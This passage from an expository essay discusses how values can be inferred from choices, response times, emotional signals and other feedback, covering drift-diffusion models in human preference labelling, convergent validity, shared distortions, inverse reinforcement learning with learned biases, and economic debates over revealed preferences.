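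If the effect is real, people who later chose the stronger answer should have answered the original question faster. On average, they did in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. This strongly supports the assumption, although the follow-up answers are also self-reports.

When questions had two possible answers, Liu and Netzer could confidently rank every pair of groups they compared on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They often couldn't do so for patience, and results for overall happiness were mixed. When questions had three possible answers, they couldn't rank any groups, because a person in the middle category moves closer to one boundary as she moves away from the other, which makes her speed hard to interpret. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, they conclude that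 the usual assumptions fail in some cases but the evidence is broadly consistent with the conventional models.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalises these results by showing what response times can reveal about any hidden quantity behind a choice between two answers, such as happiness or willingness to pay. One application tests whether extra income adds less to happiness as people get richer.

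### Timing the people who train machines

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a click shows which of two outputs a labeller prefers but not how strongly. Researchers have tried to infer the strength from the labeller's response time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) studied a program that chooses which comparisons to ask people about. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), such programs learned from substantially less data when they used response times as well as choices. That paper extends the idea to neural networks that learn rewards from comparisons already collected. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a signal of preference strength.

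Most of this work uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary, b, in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed, v, equal to the difference in value between the two, so a large difference produces a fast decision and few mistakes. Without the response times, the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule that developers already use for comparisons.

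The strength of preferences matters most when labellers disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of them mildly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and 30 per cent strongly prefer answer B (v = −2). The average preference is −0.25, which favours B, but with b = 1 the model predicts that 52 per cent of clicks will be for A. It also predicts that the labellers who strongly prefer B will take about half as long on average as the others, so response times add information to the clicks.

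Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference, even if every labeller is anonymous and answers only once. In simulations, and on data from people choosing between sooner and later payments, their method did as well as one given b in advance, while a method that used only choices had a bias that more data did not remove. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that preference labels alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but that adding response times solves this problem if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

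The main result of Echenique and colleagues assumes that all labellers have the same b, meaning that they need equally strong evidence before they click. Without this assumption, a labeller who is impatient to finish would look like one with strong opinions. Researchers also have to separate time spent reading from time spent deciding, which could be difficult when the outputs are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, so nobody can apply the method to them.

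Averaging also requires that a point of value mean the same thing for every labeller. Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons between people make sense, and measuring response times does not settle the question.

### Two errors that leave the times unchanged

Response times help separate a person's values from random noise, but the smoker's problem is different because her craving isn't random. Two short derivations from the models above show what response times leave unresolved.

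The first concerns the sign flip, which turns v into −v without changing what a person chooses. Her response times also stay the same, because they depend only on the size of v:

r(|−v|) = r(|v|)

The drift-diffusion model gives the same result, since evidence takes just as long to reach a boundary when the value difference is −v as when it is v. Like sweat on the palms, a response time indicates how much a person cares, but not in which direction. An observer can infer the direction from her choice, but only by assuming that she tends to choose what she values more. The theorem relies on this assumption too.

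The second derivation concerns a constant bias, c. Suppose the smoker acts on

v = u(smoking) − u(not smoking) + c + noise

Suppose a woman values not smoking 1 point more than smoking, but her craving always adds 2 points in favour of the cigarette. Her v then averages −1 + 2 = +1. Another woman has no craving and values smoking 1 point more than not smoking. If the noise is the same for both, they smoke equally often and take equally long to decide, so response times can't tell them apart, however many are measured. If the noise is also symmetric, both pass the test for preferring to smoke.

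The test can make a bad habit look like a firm preference. If years of practice have made the smoker reach for the packet without hesitating, an observer who times her will conclude that she wants the cigarette very much. This doesn't make the theorem wrong, because it assumes that everything apart from value averages out to zero, which excludes such a craving.

Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues suggest that response times might help when a person's choices depend on the wording of the question. Suppose a patient usually chooses surgery when his doctor tells him the chance of survival, but drugs when she tells him the chance of death. If only one of these choices passes the test, it may be the one that reflects his preference. This could work if the wording changes only the shape of the noise. If one wording frightens him in a way that always favours drugs, the noise no longer averages out to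 zero, and the choice he made out of fear may pass the test.

Some biases affect response times. In the model of *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), people who do not favour what they already have take the same average time to compare two options, whichever one they start with. A host could test a guest for this bias by pouring him tea and offering to swap it for coffee on some mornings, and doing the reverse on others. If the guest's average response times differed, that would be evidence that he favours the drink he already has. The host would still have to decide whether this is a bias or whether the guest simply dislikes wasting a drink poured for him.

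## Whether agreement between signals settles the matter

Every signal discussed so far can mislead an observer about whether the smoker wants her cigarette, but not always for the same reason. Politeness affects what she tells her doctor, her cough affects what she regrets, and climbing stairs affects her pulse. Suppose she says she wants to stop, regrets having started, looks miserable when she lights up, and has just bought nicotine patches. Anyone who still believes she wants to smoke has to explain all four signals some other way. They might say that she was being polite, that her cough had frightened her, that the smoke was stinging her eyes, and that her sister had talked her into buying the patches.

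Each excuse is plausible on its own. But if each of the four signals independently had a one-in-five chance of misleading the observer, all four would mislead him only once in 625 cases. So it seems far more likely that she wants to stop.

### Convergent validity

Psychologists call agreement between different measures of the same thing convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish it from reliability. A questionnaire that gives the same result twice is reliable, but it may make the same error both times. Evidence of validity comes from agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Independence is a matter of degree, so agreement between two similar questionnaires provides some evidence, but less than agreement between a questionnaire and a blood test.

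Two measures can also agree because they share a method. Every test picks up both the trait it is meant to measure and effects of the method, and the only way to separate the two is to measure several traits by several methods. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which used ratings by classmates and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The high correlation may mean that classmates gave high marks for everything to the children they liked, rather than that polite children are honest.

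To apply this to the smoker, an observer would have to measure her pulse when she reaches for other things as well as cigarettes. If it jumps just as much for coffee, her keys or the post, the jump adds little to what she says about smoking, even though the two appear to agree.

Campbell and Fiske doubted that researchers could usually show more than "relative validity", meaning that measures of the same trait agree more than their shared methods would explain. They also noted that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. For example, a tendency to give socially approved answers can distort one test and be what another is designed to measure. Similarly, the smoker's wish to look like someone who is about to quit distorts her answers if the doctor wants to know about cigarettes, but it may also be one of the things she values. The correlations do not show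 which it is. Statisticians have developed more elaborate models since 1959, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that the distinction between traits and methods often remains ambiguous and that researchers do not agree on which model is best.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Engineers who want a machine to learn from several signals need a rule for combining them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every kind of feedback as a choice. To interpret a choice, the machine needs the set of options, C, that the person chose from, and a "grounding", ψ, which translates each option into something the person's reward function can score, such as a robot's route. The reward function can't score a press of the off switch directly, so the grounding translates the press into the robot standing still, which can be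 scored.

The probability that a person with reward R chooses option c is then

P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the Boltzmann rule again, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. If an option could lead to several routes, R(ψ(c)) is their average score.

The options and their groundings differ for each kind of feedback:

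| Feedback | Assumed options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes | the two routes | the route she picks |
| Demonstrating a route | every route she could have shown | the route she shows |
| Switching the robot off | switch it off or do nothing | the robot staying where it is |
| Giving an instruction | every instruction she might have given | all the routes that fit her words |
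| Rewarding or punishing | reward or punish | what the robot did (reward) or what she had expected it to do (punishment) |
| Leaving a carpet untrodden | every state the room could be in | everything people could have done that would leave it in this state |

The options a person chose from can matter more than the literal meaning of what they said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

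Suppose a woman switches off a cleaning robot as it heads for her rug. Crossing the rug scores −2 if she minds the robot doing so, and 1 if she doesn't, because the floor gets cleaned. Stopping scores 0 either way. With β = 1, she would switch the robot off 88 per cent of the time if she minds and 27 per cent of the time if she doesn't, so seeing her do it raises the probability that she minds from 50 to 77 per cent. If she later picks a route around the rug over a route across it, with the same scores, the probability rises to 91 per cent.

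To combine the two signals, the machine multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R) × … × P(cₙ | R)

Each signal has its own options, grounding and β. The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given the reward, meaning that once an observer knows what the woman values, learning about one signal doesn't help him predict another.

The formula also assumes that the machine knows which options the person was choosing between. If the woman switched the robot off because her phone rang, she was choosing between noise and quiet, and the rug was irrelevant. A carpet may be clean because nobody has been home. To interpret a punishment, the machine has to know what she expected. Jeon and colleagues warn that the assumed options may be wrong, and that a machine with a poor model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

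They do not claim that the formula covers every kind of feedback, and several of the signals in earlier sections fit it badly. A smile fits if it is a message to somebody, since the person could have kept a straight face, but a racing pulse doesn't, because people don't choose their pulse from a set of options to suit their reward. The observer would need a different model for interpreting the pulse before he could multiply its probability with those of the other signals.

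### Three signals and a shared distortion

How strongly agreement between signals supports a conclusion depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a smoker is equally likely to want to stop or to go on. Her words, her regrets and her face all suggest that she wants to stop. If each signal is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds that she wants to stop become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 per cent.

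Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that something distorts all three signals and makes every one of them wrong. Three signals in favour of stopping could then arise in three ways:

- She wants to stop, nothing distorts the signals, and all three are right: 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.461.
- She wants to smoke, nothing distorts the signals, and all three happen to be wrong: 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.007.
- She wants to smoke, and the distortion makes all three wrong: 0.1.

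The probability that she wants to stop is 0.461 / (0.461 + 0.007 + 0.1), or 81 per cent. A fairly small chance of a shared distortion raises the observer's risk of being wrong from 1.5 to 19 per cent.

Collecting more signals helps less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the signals are distorted, and the observer learns only which way most of them point. When there are a great many signals, the majority is almost certainly right unless they are distorted, in which case it is certainly wrong. More signals can therefore bring his confidence in the majority close to 90 per cent, the chance that there was no distortion, but no higher.

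If he can count the individual signals, the result depends on how thorough the distortion is:

| Signals, all in agreement | No shared distortion | 10% chance that every signal is wrong | 10% chance that each signal is wrong 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 49% | 90% |

Perfect agreement between signals is suspicious if a distortion could make them all wrong at once. Ten signals that are each right 80 per cent of the time should include about two mistakes, so if all ten agree, a single cause may be behind them. One signal that disagreed would rule out such a distortion. If two signals favour stopping and one opposes it, the probability that stopping is right is 80 per cent, hardly less than if all three agreed, because full agreement leaves the distortion possible.

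Real distortions are rarely so thorough. If the distortion leaves a few signals right by chance, as in the last column, the observer sees the same mixture whether the signals are mostly right or mostly wrong. His confidence stays below 90 per cent however many signals he collects.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The observer also needs a reason to believe that each signal is right 80 per cent of the time. That figure usually comes from calibration, so it depends on what researchers took to be the right answer, such as the payments in the taxi experiment.

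Calibration can also make signals less independent than they look. Suppose a researcher trains three programs to predict what people say they want, one from smiles, one from heart rates and one from regrets. If what people say is wrong in some situation, all three programs may learn the same error and agree with one another because of it.

A researcher might try to do without known answers and work out the accuracy from how often signals agree. If two signals are independent and each is right with probability a, they agree with probability

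a² + (1 − a)²

Because of the joint sign flip, the formula gives 0.68 at both a = 0.8 and a = 0.2. Two signals that agree 68 per cent of the time could therefore each be right 80 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent of the time.

Agreement is an even less reliable measure of accuracy when the signals share a distortion. A 10 per cent chance that the distortion makes both signals wrong raises their agreement from 68 to 71 per cent but lowers each signal's accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent. A researcher who preferred the pair that agreed more often would therefore choose the less accurate pair.

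### How far feelings, faces and bodies agree

Psychologists have measured how closely emotional signals agree, which they call coherence. Many theories of emotion predict high coherence, but Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) described the evidence for this as surprisingly limited in *The tie that binds*. They and others have since produced better evidence, and *Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) compares the results of nine fairly rigorous studies.

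In a typical study, participants turn a dial to show how they feel from second to second. Meanwhile, trained observers rate their expressions or electrodes measure their facial muscles, and instruments record their bodily responses. Researchers then calculate how closely each person's signals rise and fall together.

| Participants and situation | Feeling and face | Feeling and skin conductance |
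|---|---|---|
| 59 women watching funny and sad scenes (2005) | 0.73 for amusement, 0.74 for sadness | 0.51 for amusement, −0.39 for sadness |
| 125 students watching a funny film (2011) | 0.68 | not measured |
| 160 women watching funny and sad scenes (2023) | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The same women giving a stressful speech (2023) | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 186 women discussing an upsetting film with a stranger (2014) | 0.13 | 0.07 (strength of feeling only) |

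Two yes-or-no signals that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would correlate at 0.36. The correlation for faces is higher than this when people watch films, but lower when they give a speech or talk to a stranger. The comparison is rough, since these experiments tracked gradual changes rather than yes-or-no answers. Agreement seems to be weakest in conversation, which is where an observer who wants to learn about somebody's values will usually meet them. Talking moves the face and may affect the body, which could account for part of the drop.

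People vary widely around the average. In the 2023 film experiment, the correlation between feeling and facial expression ranged from −0.72 to 0.92, so some women's faces tended to brighten as they felt worse. In the 2005 experiment, skin conductance rose with amusement but fell with sadness, so an observer who expected every strong feeling to make people sweat would have misread their reactions to the sad scenes.

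Some of the higher correlations between feelings and bodily signals result largely from how researchers calculate them. Because the body may respond late, researchers often shift one recording by up to 10 seconds in either direction, which yields 21 correlations per person, and then keep the largest. Some also ignore whether it is positive or negative. A Japanese study of 56 people calculated the correlation between how aroused participants felt and their skin conductance with and without the signs. During an amusing film, the correlation averaged almost exactly 0 with the signs and 0.44 without them. During a neutral film, the average without the signs was even higher, at 0.60. Picking the largest of many correlations and discarding its sign will produce apparent agreement even from noise, so these figures are weak evidence that the body follows feelings.

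The implications of low coherence for values depend on what an emotion is. In the view Mauss and colleagues call latent, a charging bear triggers fear, which causes the feeling, the scream and the racing heart. If these signals disagree, at least one is a poor guide to the fear. In the emergent view, no central fear produces the responses, and people recognise an emotion when enough responses happen to occur together. The signals may then disagree without any being wrong. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* describes a related family of theories, in which feelings arise when the brain combines bodily signals with the situation and the person's goals. These theories predict that coherence will usually be modest.

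Mauss and colleagues conclude that the signals show some coherence, but that the amount varies with the person, the emotion, the situation and the pair of signals. A single figure such as 80 per cent is therefore hard to justify for any of them.

### Causes that signals share

When several signals agree, an observer can be fairly sure that independent noise did not produce the result. A faulty sensor or one polite lie to the doctor would not also change the smoker's face and her shopping. Agreement does much less to rule out a single cause that affects all the signals, and several such causes are common.

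Suppose everybody the smoker knows disapproves of smoking. She may tell her doctor she wants to stop, look guilty when she lights up, express regret to her sister and buy patches where her husband will see them. All four signals would then come from her wish for approval. Her audience also affects which signals an observer should combine. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes a theory that people have two fairly separate emotional systems, one fast and automatic, which includes bodily responses, and one more deliberate, which includes reports and behaviour. Measures agree better within a system than between the two. If the theory is right, an observer should give less weight to a match between her words and her behaviour than to a match between her words and her pulse.

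A man who thinks of himself as an opera lover may buy a season ticket, praise every performance, look rapt in his seat and remember the evening fondly. He need not be lying to anyone. His self-image shapes what he does, notices and recalls, so he could be bored for much of the third act without any of these signals revealing it.

A woman with a nut allergy refuses a slice of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains nuts. She says no at once, grimaces, and feels her heart race. Her words, response time, face and pulse all suggest that she dislikes the cake, but they all depend on the same mistake, and she might love the cake if she knew it had no nuts.

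When the smoker sees a packet of cigarettes, a craving could make her reach for it quickly, brighten her face, raise her pulse and lead her to say "I'd love one". These signals would agree with one another just as well as the ones in favour of stopping. An observer who saw her only during cravings might collect many such signals and confidently conclude that she wants to smoke.

The joint sign flip also survives any amount of agreement, since it leaves the probability of every signal unchanged.

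### What disagreement can show

Averaging conflicting signals may discard useful information. Suppose a smoker tells her doctor she wants to stop but writes on an anonymous questionnaire that she doesn't. The average is "undecided", but the difference suggests that the doctor's presence affected her answer. If she says both times that she wants to stop but still smokes every evening, politeness is a poor explanation, and habit, craving or a sincere mistake about herself is more plausible.

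Disagreement can also show that a person is managing her emotions. When researchers told some of the women discussing the upsetting film to suppress their emotions, their faces matched their feelings less closely than did the faces of women given no such instruction. In a 2018 experiment with a sad film, however, similar instructions made no clear difference. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* suggests that a mismatch between feeling and face may help older people cope. A machine that treated every mismatch as measurement error would miss signs that a person is managing her emotions.

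Sometimes signals disagree because they measure different things, as with the rats whose "wanting" and "liking" diverged. A smoker's pulse may accurately reflect a craving while she accurately reports a plan to stop. Averaging the two signals would measure neither the craving nor the plan.

An observer who suspects that several signals share a cause can remove that cause and see whether the signals change. He can tell the woman that the cake contains no nuts. If she then takes a slice, smiles and calms down, her earlier signals all depended on her believing that it did. He can also let the smoker answer questions anonymously and, with her permission, film her when she is alone. If nothing changes, the presence of other people probably wasn't the cause.

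The test is much harder to apply to a self-image or to norms learned in childhood, because a person still has them after she leaves the room. If she has come to accept those norms, they may now be part of her values rather than a distortion of them.

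## Assumptions that could fix the interpretation

An observer has to accept at least one judgement about what a signal means, however many signals he collects about the smoker. He could treat some cases as already solved, trust one kind of evidence above the rest, or weigh several kinds against one another. He could also decide that the judgement is part of what the word "values" means.

### Starting from cases where the reward is known

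An observer who has seen a man arrive too late for his train ten times can safely assume that he wanted to catch it each time, and conclude that he underestimates how long the journey takes. The observer can then allow for this error when it is less obvious what the man wants. This is calibration again, applied to the planner instead of the interpretation model.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests a version of this idea. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An algorithm that allows only for random errors can't determine whether she underestimated the work and had hoped to finish earlier, or overestimated it and had hoped to finish even later. Since nobody has a complete list of human biases to program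 in, the paper uses a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour.

The researchers gave the network the behaviour of simulated travellers crossing grids of 14 by 14 squares. In each grid, seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some travellers planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways, and half of the twelve types also made random errors. In one version, the researchers supplied the rewards on 7,000 grids and used the network to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In another, they withheld all the rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted this learned planner and the inferred rewards together to fit the travellers' behaviour. They scored each inferred reward by how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued that reward.

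| How the network got its planner | Share of the best possible score, averaged over all travellers |
|---|---|
| Assumed that travellers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

The network that started from nothing recovered almost none of the reward, but it predicted behaviour best. For travellers who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of moves after the researchers rearranged the walls, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started from a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this kind of result is possible.

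Even the better networks were not very good. For the travellers who planned perfectly, an exact model of perfect planning recovered 98 per cent of the possible score, while the networks that learned recovered 87 to 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that networks lost more by planning imprecisely than they gained by learning the biases.

An observer who is wrong about a person's biases can end up with worse beliefs about her preferences than if he had learned nothing. Suppose a woman eats at the first café she comes to, without looking round the corner, where there is another. Her choice is no evidence of which café she would like better, but an observer who wrongly assumes that she compared them may become 90 per cent sure that she prefers the first. A common way to score such beliefs is with a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the observer gave to the truth. If half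 of all such customers would prefer the other café, his average penalty is ½(0.105) + ½(2.303) = 1.20. It would have been 0.69 if he had stayed at even odds.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in simulations with many kinds of bias. A robot that treated systematically biased people as merely noisy could end up with a worse estimate of their rewards than it had before observing them. Its estimates were usually much better when it modeled the type of bias correctly, even if it had the strength wrong.

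They also found that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about what a person values than rational behaviour does. In one simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not she cared about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. Guessing which of four possible rewards a driver had gives an average penalty of 1.386. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced this only to 1.383, while watching the most short-sighted one reduced it to 0.690, about the penalty for guessing between two rewards.

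Both teams simulated their subjects, so they knew the true rewards. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not have checked their answers with real people. Experimenters could ask participants what they wanted, but experimenters who misjudged the biases in those reports would never find out. The payments in the taxi experiment were one attempt to solve this problem, but they work only for people who want the money.

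Calibration also has to carry over from the solved cases to the unsolved ones. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way in similar environments, and call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks. A man's record with trains may be a good guide to how he will manage airports, but a poor one to how he handles a craving, since catching a train doesn't involve one. An observer could look for solved cases that involve cravings, such as smokers who have paid for a clinic and then smoke in the car park. But to count those as solved, he must already have decided that the payment, rather than the cigarette, shows what they want.

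The best defence of calibration is that it requires a weaker assumption than the usual one of rationality. An observer can also test a calibrated model on solved cases that he held back, though he can't test it on the smoker.

### Trusting choices alone

Some economists would not look for solved cases, because they don't think there is anything behind a choice to discover. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that saying someone prefers tea to coffee means only that she would choose tea. On this view, economic models aren't about brains or feelings, so evidence about either can't refute them. They also argue that it isn't an economist's job to tell people they have chosen badly.

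A 2006 post on the economics site Econlib accepts that two fields with different subjects can't contradict each other. For example, no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the post criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to separating economics from psychology by definition. Camerer makes a similar criticism in *The case for mindful economics*, arguing that defining a subject provides no evidence about which data would be useful within it.

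Camerer also offers a case where brain data predicted choices. Many people dislike bets with unknown odds, a trait economists call ambiguity aversion. In one experiment, people with less of this aversion had less activity in a region at the front of the brain. The researchers extended the trend to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to the region would score 0.85 on their measure of the trait. The patients' choices later gave a score of 0.82. The prediction was impressively close, but Gul and Pesendorfer could accept it and keep their definition, because the researchers tested it against the patients' choices.

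Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any procedure for observing choices.

The choice-only view suits an economist who wants to predict how a cigarette tax will affect sales, but it is no use to a smoker's doctor. If "prefers" means "chooses", the smoker prefers each cigarette when she lights it, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is making a mistake.

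Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, hold that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, provided that the economist adds an assumption about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads three times. A woman may bet on either side, and a correct bet pays $11 on heads but only $10 on tails. She bets on tails. If she wants only the money and is indifferent to risk, she must think that tails has a probability p for which

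10p > 11(1 − p)

so p is above 52 per cent. Since the coin is fair, she has made a mistake. If she enjoys betting on tails, however, she may have made none, and the bet itself can't show which it is.

Bernheim (2008) sees serious difficulties both in recovering hidden objectives from incoherent choices and in measuring well-being directly. He prefers an approach he developed with Antonio Rangel, which defines welfare in terms of choice but allows for inconsistency. In its simplest form, option A counts as better than option B only if the person never picks B when both are available. This rule therefore can't rank smoking against stopping for a smoker who throws her cigarettes away every morning and buys more every evening. To rank them, an economist would have to disregard either her morning choices or her evening ones, and would need evidence other than her choices to justify doing so.

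### Trusting felt experience

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. If experience is what matters, a person makes a mistake when she chooses the option that feels worse, and an observer can find that mistake by comparing the two utilities.

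To compare whole experiences, he needs a way to add up moments. The three researchers start from a record of how good or bad each moment felt, with a neutral point at zero, and propose three rules:

- Adding a stretch of neutral experience makes the whole neither better nor worse.
- Making any moment feel better never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better.

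They prove that anyone who follows these rules must rank experiences by a sum over time,

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling at time t and v converts the ratings to a scale that can be added. Judgements about duration fix this scale. If one minute of pain rated 7 is as bad as two minutes rated 6, for instance, then v must make the first pain twice as bad as the second.

The rules imply that the men who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial made a mistake. Adding half a minute of neutral experience to the short trial leaves it exactly as bad, and replacing that neutral half-minute with mild pain makes the whole worse. The longer trial was therefore worse than the short one.

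In principle, an observer could apply the same method to the smoker. He would add up her pleasures, cravings and fits of coughing over a lifetime of smoking and over one in which she stops and has a miserable month, then compare the totals. Few other proposals offer such a definite answer.

But many people want things besides good experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Similarly, some people who have adapted to a serious chronic illness report being almost as happy as healthy people, but would still give up a great deal to be cured.

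A defender of experience can reply that people who refuse the machine are imagining how dreadful the tank would feel, or don't believe it would work. That may explain some refusals, but it doesn't explain why medical students ranked hospitals partly by prestige, a choice that involved no machine. Kahneman himself later gave a more modest reply, that experienced utility is an important part of well-being but not all of it. An observer who accepts this still has to find out what the other parts are and how much they count.

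He also needs an interpretation model for the feelings, because ratings of each moment are self-reports too. People asked during an experience have less to remember than people asked afterwards, which removes one source of error, but they can still answer out of politeness or use the rating scale differently from one another.

### Weighing several imperfect indicators

An observer who doesn't trust any one signal on its own could use several and look for the answer that most of them support. Beshears, Choi and colleagues recommend this to economists in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008). They distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain what people do, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests.

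"How Are Preferences Revealed?" lists five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to differ from their true interests: when they passively accept a default, when the decision is complicated, when they have little experience of it, when somebody is marketing something to them, and when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Defaults can have a large effect. At four American companies, between 25 and 43 per cent of new employees joined the pension plan within six months if they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 per cent if the company enrolled them unless they objected. Few people can have had a firm preference about joining that depended on whether enrolment was automatic.

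A person's preference about an act can reverse when the time to act arrives. Suppose someone gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, and can make an effort that loses her 4 points immediately and gains her 6 a day later. A week before, she values the effort at −½(4) + ½(6) = +1, so she plans to make it. When the day comes, she values it at −4 + ½(6) = −1, so she doesn't. We can infer both preferences from her choices, but not which one represents her interests.

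Beshears and colleagues then describe six ways to estimate what people's interests are, none of which they consider ideal.

| Approach | What the economist does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | fits a model of both wants and errors, then states which parts count as interests | expensive, and unreliable if the model is wrong |
| Active decisions | removes the default and makes people choose | a few people still don't choose |
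| Asymptotic choice | gives more weight to the choices of experienced people | needs a situation in which experience teaches |
| Aggregated choices | averages many people's choices so that errors cancel | errors may all point the same way, and averages hide differences |
| Self-reports | asks people what they want | people may answer to make an impression |
| Informed preferences | consults experts and educated choosers | some "education" is marketing |

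Credit card fees show how experience can separate mistakes from wants. New cardholders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had their cards for years, and paying a fee makes them about a third less likely to pay the same fee a month later. If they had been happy to pay $30 to settle a bill late, they would have had no reason to stop.

Several approaches suggest that people want to save more for their pensions. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said that they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. At another firm, more new employees joined the pension plan when they had to choose whether to join than when they were left to sign up themselves. Beshears and colleagues think that governments may give advice in such cases, if people remain free to ignore it. Where the approaches give ambiguous or contradictory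 results, they want governments to stay out.

This is a sensible rule for governments, but it can leave the smoker without advice. Beshears and colleagues report that 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. Most doctors would agree with the smokers who want to quit. But people who have smoked for thirty years have had time to learn what smoking is like, so an economist who gives extra weight to experienced choosers would have to count their continued smoking as evidence in favour of it. The economist might reply that nicotine keeps people from acting on what they learn. That is plausible, but it assumes an answer to the question of which choices to trust, which the six approaches were supposed to help settle.

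The indicators may also agree because they share a cause. Financial experts tell people to save more, and employees who have heard the advice may repeat it in a survey.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of treating departures from rational choice as errors and reconstructing the preferences underneath. They argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe this agent exists. *Debiasing or regularisation?* distinguishes two interpretations of "true preference" in this kind of economics. Debiasing means removing errors to uncover a preference the person really has, while regularisation means tidying her inconsistent choices into a consistent set. An economist who only regularises doesn't have to assume an inner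 agent, but can no longer claim to have discovered what the smoker really wanted.

### Making the judgement part of the definition

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong argues that no fact about the world settles what a person's preferences are. To say that she has certain preferences is to take a stance towards her, or to interpret her in a way that suits some purpose. If so, the assumptions that favour one interpretation over another are part of what people mean by "preferences", and no experiment could show that those assumptions are false.

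Armstrong was answering a reader called Veedrac, who had objected to the sign flip. Veedrac argued that a planner and its reversed version may be equally simple mathematically, but that Armstrong had not shown the same for physical people. Perhaps a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly reversed competence.

Armstrong replies that the first description feels simpler because people have an "empathy machine", an evolved ability to understand others by treating them as like oneself. It lets people predict one another well, so they feel they have discovered its conclusions rather than assumed them. But it also led people to explain the weather by the moods of gods. Most people find "Thor is angry" easier to grasp than the theory of electromagnetism, although a computer program that captured Thor's anger would be far longer.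 For a machine without human empathy, the simplest description might be that everyone is fully rational, and Armstrong says this conclusion "would not be wrong".

He could also reply that both descriptions are of the same body, with the same neurons firing in the same order, so the physics is equally complicated in both cases and only the labels differ. Veedrac's objection would succeed if a plausible theory of how brains represent goals made one labelling simpler than the other. Such a theory would give an observer the labelled white-box knowledge that a scan alone can't supply, but nobody has one yet.

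If the assumptions belong to the definition, we next need to find out which ones people use. *Normative assumptions* begins with the logical rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. To apply this rule, people must judge when two situations are the same in every way that matters, and they base that judgment on emotions and on the stories they tell about themselves.

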